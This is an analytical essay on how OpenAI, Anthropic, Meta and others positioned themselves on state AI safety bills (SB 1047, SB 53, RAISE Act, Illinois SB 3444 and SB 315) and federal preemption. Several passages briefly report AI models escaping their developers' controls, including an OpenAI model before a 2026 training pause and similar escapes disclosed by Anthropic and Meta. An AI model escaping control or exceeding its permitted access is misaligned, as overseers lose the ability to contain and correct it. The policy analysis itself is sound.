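Dearnaley's comment on LessWrong contains the best defence of waiting for others before slowing down. In its example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then make the world more dangerous by stopping alone, though a joint slowdown would be better than either outcome. The example puts numbers on the case Anthropic made in February for dropping its pause promise, but the numbers are hypothetical and the conclusion depends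 on them.

### Responses from Sacks and the White House

Sacks spent 12 September arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same concerns catch up. That night he effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reported. If they did not, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election ploy, with the midterms 51 days away.

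Sacks's September challenge was a good one, because he asked for evidence that would distinguish a company that wanted to slow down from one that only wanted rules for everybody else. OpenAI paused training later that month, but only after one of its models had escaped its controls. Anthropic came closer to meeting the challenge with its November delay, which no incident or law had forced. Axios reported in December that Sacks nevertheless called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He could argue that a six-week delay is too short to prove much, but he had not said in September how long would be enough.

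President Trump's administration took up parts of the agenda but did not limit the pace of AI development. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge from September, recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. During a Chinese state visit the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not itself slow development, but the two governments could use it to begin the coordination that Amodei and Hassabis had both said in January they needed in order to go slower.

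## Company positions on California's AI safety bills

A company's position on a particular bill is better evidence of what rules it would accept than its support for regulation in general. General support carries little risk because nobody yet knows what the rules would be. California's legislature passed the first American frontier safety bill to reach a governor, so companies have been taking positions on bills there since 2024.

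### Altman's request for licensing in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, and Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping. He did not want the rules to burden small companies or open-source projects.

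Licensing is a demanding form of regulation because a company needs permission before it acts. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which would have left developers much freer. Altman's testimony is a useful baseline for judging OpenAI's later positions, but he was talking about federal law and never promised to support a state that regulated AI before Congress did.

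### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version of 30 April required developers to make "a positive safety determination before initiating training", according to a coalition letter against the bill published by the trade association SIIA (2024). That version came closer than any other to regulating the decision to train a model. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), and lawmakers then softened it over the summer.

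The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models given at least $10 million of further training. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

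Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

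SB 1047 would have made frontier safety frameworks a legal requirement and set a minimum standard for them. A developer could have chosen the details of its protocol, but following a weak one would not have been enough if a court found that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

### Who supported and opposed SB 1047

OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the bill on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, mainly because it thought states should not regulate frontier models. It argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the necessary expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. It also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. OpenAI thought states should focus on issues such as biased hiring, deepfakes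 and data centres.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would oversee them, it objected to who was regulating and hardly at all to the rules themselves. Its warning about companies leaving California was weak, because SB 1047 applied to developers doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters. Its argument about expertise was better, because testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge.

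OpenAI's preference for federal regulation was consistent with Altman's testimony. But the federal measures it praised in the letter fell far short of what he had requested. They included voluntary commitments, a bill giving congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, and bills on research access and education. None would have required a developer to get a licence.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state punish a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It also objected to a proposed Frontier Model Division that would issue detailed guidance, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Lawmakers removed the division from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred.

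In its August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between its suggestions and the original. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It particularly liked the requirement that developers adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, since nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It also thought developers would write better protocols if courts considered the quality of those protocols when deciding who was liable for a catastrophe.

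Anthropic still disliked several provisions, including those that let state officials set binding requirements for auditors and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. It also considered the incident reporting deadlines too short and the whistleblower protections too open to abuse, and it saw the identity checks on cloud computing customers as a problem. On OpenAI's main argument, Anthropic's view was that federal law might be better in theory, but Congress would probably not act in time.

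Google and Meta raised concerns in letters to Wiener, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to developing and releasing AI. It had a particular reason to worry, because it published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download and could not control how people used them. Lawmakers partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, though a developer could still be sued for releasing weights without reasonable care. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also opposed the bill.

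Musk supported SB 1047. On 26 August he wrote that it was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill, and said he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. His company xAI was building a very large computing cluster and would probably have been covered by the law. Supporting the bill could therefore have hurt his own interests, unlike signing the 2023 pause letter.

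### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

The argument about settings resembles Montgomery's from 2023. It suits a system that screens job applicants better than one that could help design a pathogen, because the danger of helping to design a pathogen depends mainly on what the model can do. Newsom did not rule out regulating frontier models, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then wrote a new bill that Newsom could sign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025).

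### How SB 53 differed

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, emphasised its provisions for disclosing safety protocols and protecting whistleblowers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the Governor of California's (2025) summary.

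| Subject | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety rules | A protocol, plus a duty to take reasonable care | A published framework whose safeguards the developer chooses |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban on release |
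| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees generally | Protection mainly for staff who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

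Tech Policy Press called SB 53 a more limited version of SB 1047, the vetoed bill, and SB 53's penalties are much lower. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and ignored where people used them. SB 53 does the same, but he accepted it once the duties were lighter. It also lets developers weaken their frameworks if they publish and explain the changes. Anthropic could therefore remove its pause promise in February 2026, when the law was already in force. SB 1047 would have allowed this too, but it would still have banned Anthropic from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

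### Positions on SB 53 before and after it became law

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, four months before the signing, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about requiring companies to get government approval in advance, as Cruz said Europe did. Altman replied that this would be "disastrous". This reversed his 2023 position, when he proposed a licensing agency that would have required such approval. Both hearings were about federal policy, so a change of venue cannot explain the reversal.

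OpenAI's August 2025 open letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), no longer argued that California should leave frontier safety to Congress. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, instead asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 by name. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) called the new position a turnaround in strategy and linked it to the failure of a Republican attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

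The EU half of the proposal was fairly reasonable, since a company that follows the code already does much of what California was considering. The federal half would have left SB 53 with little effect. OpenAI's agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation covered tests of its models' national security capabilities, and a company could take part in such tests without publishing a framework or protecting its whistleblowers. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical newsletter essay, pointed out that the comprehensive federal framework OpenAI wanted did not exist. The essay argued that if OpenAI wanted national rules, it should campaign for a federal law with the main provisions of SB 53.

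The bill that reached Newsom lacked the broad exemption OpenAI had proposed, but it lets the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed what it called a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It repeated that it would prefer federal regulation but said that powerful AI would keep advancing without agreement in Washington. It also said that the law would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. If so, the law required less change from Anthropic, though a legal duty is still worth having because it also applies to competitors and is harder to abandon than a voluntary practice. Shortly before the endorsement, lawmakers had removed a requirement for outside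 audits that would have started in 2030.

Meta lobbied against SB 53 and then called the law a positive step. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news story reposted on a blog, described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta. Google's position was less visible. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, but if he also endorsed SB 53, it drew little attention.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

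By July 2026, OpenAI was praising the laws it had once wanted Congress to pre-empt. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the company's new approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that then become the basis for a national standard.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in that month and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

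On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to SB 53. The request addressed a gap, but OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped onto the internet but was caught before it reached anyone's data might not count as a serious incident.

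The request also came only ten days before California's legislature was due to finish its session, so lawmakers had little chance of amending the law before 2027. OpenAI could have raised the problem in 2025, when lawmakers were still deciding what the bill would count as an incident, although it had less reason then to expect one like this.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb the costs if the requirements eventually applied to them. OpenAI had already paid for much of the monitoring it wanted the law to require, so it would gain an advantage over any company that had not. But SB 53's computing threshold exempts most start-ups, and lawmakers could address Kimura's concern by keeping it high. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed similar escapes, so there was a good case for applying the requirements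 to all frontier developers.

### The four bills OpenAI endorsed in September

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supported four more California bills. All four had passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature.

| Bill | What it does | Who has new duties | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI risks | Organisations seeking the designation | 9 September |
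| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from certain audits | Auditors | 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Protects under-18s who use companion chatbots | Chatbot operators, including OpenAI | 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and the machines that make it | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers | 30 September |

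*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that sets requirements for assessors' expertise, methods and independence but does not require developers to undergo an assessment. AB 1405 regulates people who audit the systems companies use to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they might fragment AI standards. OpenAI had made a similar argument against SB 1047.

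These two laws could still matter if a state or Congress later requires audits, because California will have begun to identify the qualified auditors needed. OpenAI said it wanted mandatory independent assessments at the federal level and that California could help build the system in the meantime.

SB 1119 is the only one of the four bills that directly imposes substantial duties on OpenAI. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. Chatbot operators must assess risks to children, submit to independent audits, offer parental controls and have procedures for responding to suicidal users. By default, they must limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's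 Law* (2026) that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

OpenAI (2026) had already backed that bill in a letter of 28 August. The company said many of the protections matched features of ChatGPT for Teens, and praised lawmakers for preserving teenagers' access to AI and responsible uses of the chatbot's memory. It did not mention the daily limits, but hoped for chances to "improve key provisions" while the state put the law into effect. OpenAI accepted a real burden, though it had prepared for much of it and may still try to soften some of the rules.

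AB 1864 addresses the risk that someone will use AI to design a pathogen and then order the genetic material to make it. A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis (2026) shows that the bill relied on 2024 federal screening guidance, which equipment makers would have to follow to sell in California. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists checks on customers and the material they order. The safeguard costs OpenAI nothing, and it is sensible because it works even if the pathogen's designer used an AI model that no American company controls.

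Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 within hours of OpenAI's announcement, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which also noted that Anthropic had endorsed them a month earlier. OpenAI's support came too late to help either bill through the legislature. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That jump is a plausible reason to want better auditors and biological screening, but it explains much less about OpenAI's support for SB 1119, since the dangers chatbots pose to teenagers were already clear in 2025.

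### Did the companies change, or did the bills?

California's AI safety bills changed more than Anthropic's preferences did. SB 53 has longer reporting deadlines than SB 1047, narrower whistleblower protections and no identity checks for cloud customers, all of which Anthropic had requested or hinted at in 2024. It also has no compulsory audits that state officials could shape. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and fully endorsed SB 53, as one would expect if its preferences had stayed the same.

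However, Anthropic also accepted less than it had called essential. In its August 2024 letter, it warned that transparency alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its own framework, but does little to a company whose framework is weak. Anthropic's endorsement was reasonable if SB 53 was the strongest bill Newsom would sign, as his veto of SB 1047 suggested it might be.

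Meta's best arguments against SB 1047 concerned open models. They hardly applied to SB 53, which has no shutdown rule and no duty of reasonable care, but Meta still lobbied against the bill and praised it only after it became law. The softer requirements may have made the law easier for Meta to accept, but they weren't enough to win the company's support when it could have helped the bill pass.

OpenAI changed its position on state regulation. In 2024 it objected to states regulating frontier models at all. SB 53 puts a state agency and the attorney general in charge of regulating them, so its lighter duties do not resolve that objection. OpenAI also said in 2024 that the federal government was best placed to manage biological risks. In 2026 it endorsed a California law on those risks, though the law relies on federal guidance. Lehane's September statement that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53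 is true of its position since the signing, but it omits the months when the company was trying to weaken the bill.

It is less clear how far OpenAI has changed its position on what regulation should contain. In California it has accepted published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a voluntary system of assessments. It has not endorsed any state law with SB 1047's stricter provisions, such as a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models or penalties that rise with the cost of training, but no California bill since 2024 has included them.

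At the federal level, OpenAI has moved back towards the position Altman took before the Senate in 2023. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment of the most capable models, and for common standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for a licensing agency.

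## Federal preemption and the bills in New York and Illinois

OpenAI wants Congress to override SB 53, California's frontier safety law, provided that a federal law first adopts similar rules. In 2025 the company had asked for a purely voluntary scheme in place of state laws. A company's support for federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what would replace the state laws.

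### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject, even if their rules would not conflict with federal law. When Congress passes a federal rule, it can let states set stricter rules (making the federal rule a "floor") or prohibit them from doing so (making it a "ceiling").

Suppose Illinois requires AI developers to hire outside auditors and Congress requires them only to publish a safety framework. Illinois could keep its audit requirement if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Almost every large developer does business in Illinois, so a weak ceiling would free them from the audits and give the public little in return. But if Congress required audits and let a federal agency block dangerous models, even a ceiling would make regulation stricter than it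 is in any state today.

Companies want a single rule partly because they train one model and sell it in every state. They can't easily train a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest state tends to set the rule for the whole country. Complying with many laws also costs money, and two laws might conflict.

The cost of complying with several state laws depends on how much they differ. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements. California gives developers 15 days to report most safety incidents and Illinois gives them 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Companies can reasonably complain about the number of state AI bills, but so far the differences between these three laws are a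 weak objection to them.

### OpenAI's 2025 request to the White House

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for President Trump's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). The company proposed that developers work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Developers would share what they learned about risks and give officials access to models where appropriate. In return, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

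OpenAI asked that companies that took part receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Lehane as saying that avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive to join. His example was SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed six months earlier. MultiState counts only a handful of bills each session that deal with catastrophic AI risks, so OpenAI's request did not concern most of the 781 bills.

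Lehane also argued that state laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is probably true, but it is just as true of federal laws, so the argument supports lighter regulation of American companies at both the state and federal levels.

In *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, Meyer (2025) contrasted OpenAI's request with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. The contrast is fair, because Altman had proposed a federal agency in 2023 that could refuse a licence, while OpenAI now proposed a federal office that companies could ignore. OpenAI did acknowledge, in a footnote to its submission, that only Congress could preempt state laws.

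### The moratorium and the executive order

Republicans in Congress soon proposed a much broader measure. On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The ban would have covered laws on deepfakes and automated hiring as well as frontier safety, and the bill included no federal rules to replace them.

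The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Altman had told senators in May that it was hard to see how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In an essay for The New York Times, Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

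Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and two of them, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

That autumn, supporters again failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also put some states' broadband funds at risk and called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws. The order could discourage states from regulating AI but could not repeal their laws, as OpenAI had recognised in its footnote nine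 months earlier.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that included barring states from regulating AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). By then New York had passed its own law, and Illinois was considering two very different bills.

### New York's RAISE Act

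New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, about a week after Trump's order, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The agreed version drops that ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large.

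New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version of its bill after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Before Hochul signed the act, Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and said that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, opposed the bill. Google's and Microsoft's views drew little attention.

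OpenAI worked mainly through the governor. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, believes OpenAI weakened the law by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Calvin is a frequent opponent of the company, which subpoenaed him in 2025. But Lehane also told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors. Lobbyists have reason to overstate their influence, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that anyone had an outsized role in California. Still, Lehane and Calvin agree that OpenAI tried to shape New York's law through Hochul.

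After the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act and repeated that they wanted a federal law. Neither had necessarily changed its position, since New York had largely copied California's law, as OpenAI wanted, and Hochul had cut the fines by 90% after Clark objected to them.

### OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois on 4 February 2026. It would have limited the liability of companies whose frontier models caused "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come about in one of two ways, according to PPC Land:

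- someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations or over $100 million of computing power to train. It shielded a developer from liability if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by signing a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. Those two options closely resemble the ones OpenAI asked Newsom to accept in August 2025.

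Ordinary carelessness would therefore not have been enough to make a developer liable for a catastrophe. Suppose a company negligently misread its own tests and a terrorist then used its model to make a pathogen that killed 500 people. If the company had completed the required paperwork, the victims' families could not have recovered damages from it. The bill would not have protected the company if the same mistake had led to 20 deaths, because it covered only the worst disasters, which are the ones frontier safety policy is supposed to prevent.

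OpenAI testified for the bill. In April, a spokesperson told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team argued that state laws could help if they moved the country towards harmonised federal rules. The bill suited that aim because the whole act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

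Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The company supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Two law professors told Munis that SB 3444 set far too low a standard. Anat Lior said the law usually holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and Gabriel Weil called the bill's near-total protection "pretty indefensible".

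Even Cunningham wrote to Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief for AI developers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, suggested requiring companies to carry insurance, because insurers would then have a reason to work out how large the risks were. An insurance requirement would have been a better compromise than SB 3444, which limited what victims could recover without providing another source of compensation.

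### The switch to SB 315

By mid-May, OpenAI had rejected the liability shield in SB 3444 and endorsed a stricter bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduced a report from the newsletter Transformer that quoted Niedermeyer's written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the shield as an endorsement.

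This is hard to accept as a full explanation. The shield was the bill's central provision and comes first in the legislature's summary. OpenAI testified for the bill without objecting to the shield, and had asked the White House for liability protections a year earlier, so people had good reason to think it wanted one. OpenAI may have cared mostly about harmonisation and given the rest too little thought. Calvin described its state lobbying before the switch as "reactive and haphazard". Either way, OpenAI stopped supporting the shield only after strong public criticism.

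The new bill, SB 315, grew out of SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported in April. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored it, and both companies testified in favour. The Illinois Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May. The next day SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

| Subject | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
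|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Published safety plan | A condition for protection from liability | Compulsory for large developers |
| Outside audits | None | Every year, starting in 2028 |
| Liability for catastrophe | Only for intentional or reckless conduct, if the developer meets the conditions | No shield, and no new civil liability |
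| Fines | No clear means of enforcing the safety plan | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Outcome | Stalled in committee | Signed on 6 July 2026 |

Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on what has happened as a result.

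The audit requirement divided the industry. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that TechNet, an industry lobby, objected to private auditors making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor, and lawmakers then added rules about who could serve as one. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, said that audits would divert scarce money to lawyers and lobbyists. This is not yet a strong objection because the requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but Kudon said that more companies would pass that threshold as AI grew.

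Supporters saw a different weakness. Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own framework (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). A company with a poor framework and a dangerous model could pass. Even so, audits would make it harder for a company to claim to follow rules that it ignores.

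Anthropic's conduct in Illinois was more consistent than OpenAI's, but SB 315, the law it welcomed, was weaker in one respect than SB 3261, the bill it had backed in April. SB 3261 would have made developers liable for harm to children, whereas lawmakers amended SB 315 to clarify that it created no civil liability. Anthropic was among the parties that requested the final set of amendments, which delayed the audits until 2028, though it is not clear which amendments it wanted.

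### How "reverse federalism" works

In May 2026, a few weeks before Illinois passed its law, Lehane told Politico that he had modelled "reverse federalism", OpenAI's plan to build a national standard out of matching state laws, on data privacy. Technology companies had promoted near-identical state privacy laws while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Many privacy advocates regarded those state laws as gifts to the industry.

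The plan can work with only a few states. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market, according to Dougherty. Large developers are unlikely to abandon that much business, and once they have a safety framework and an auditor for those three states, they have little reason not to use them elsewhere.

OpenAI does not want states to keep adding rules indefinitely. In July, Lehane said the essential elements of a state law were a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these elements and said states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

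OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed a federal law based on the three states' laws, with annual audits, security requirements, whistleblower protections and no "blanket safe harbors" from liability. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough staff and expertise, developers would also have to let it evaluate their most capable models before release. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks, but states could still regulate subjects such as child protection and electricity.

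Under the proposed evaluation, the federal agency could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. An understaffed agency's evaluations might therefore become a formality. OpenAI's concern about delay is legitimate, but Congress could address it by funding the agency properly and letting it extend the deadline for models that look dangerous.

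The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, also points out that Congress can override state laws in a day, but the government may need years to develop reliable tests and certify assessors. If preemption came first, state rules would end before the federal system worked. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until that system was running. OpenAI's wording, which places preemption after a comprehensive framework is "in place", is compatible with this approach, but a framework could count as "in place" once it is enacted, long before anyone can enforce it.

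### A new goal or a new route?

The case that OpenAI has changed only how it pursues national standards rests largely on Lehane's account. He told Politico that matching state laws would in effect create "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". OpenAI asked for preemption in March 2025 and again in June 2026, and SB 3444 would have given way to federal rules automatically. On this reading, the company turned to the states because the moratorium had failed and California was going to regulate anyway. Lehane said much the same when he described the question in those states as "what kind" of rules they would choose, rather than whether they would regulate.

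That explains the turn to the states, but not the audits. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that was stricter than California's or New York's law and made the three less alike. If it had wanted only uniform and undemanding rules, it should have asked Illinois to copy the other two states, as Calvin had expected. Kudon complained that the bill broke the principle that all three states should follow one framework. Calvin, who had little reason to flatter OpenAI, called its endorsement a pleasant surprise and thought Illinois looked like a "deliberate reset".

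In its 2025 submission, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation and asked for liability protection. In its 2026 blueprint, it accepted compulsory audits and evaluations and rejected blanket liability protection. OpenAI thus reversed its position on what federal rules should contain and moved towards stricter regulation. Its position on who should make the rules has hardly changed. It still wants Congress to have the final say and states to stop regulating frontier safety once Congress has acted.

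So OpenAI still wants a single national rule, but it now accepts a much stronger one. If Congress offered preemption with weaker rules, OpenAI's response would help show how firmly it holds that view. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption of state laws was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Lehane called the draft a "productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support". He did not endorse all of it, but he did not object to the breadth of its preemption.

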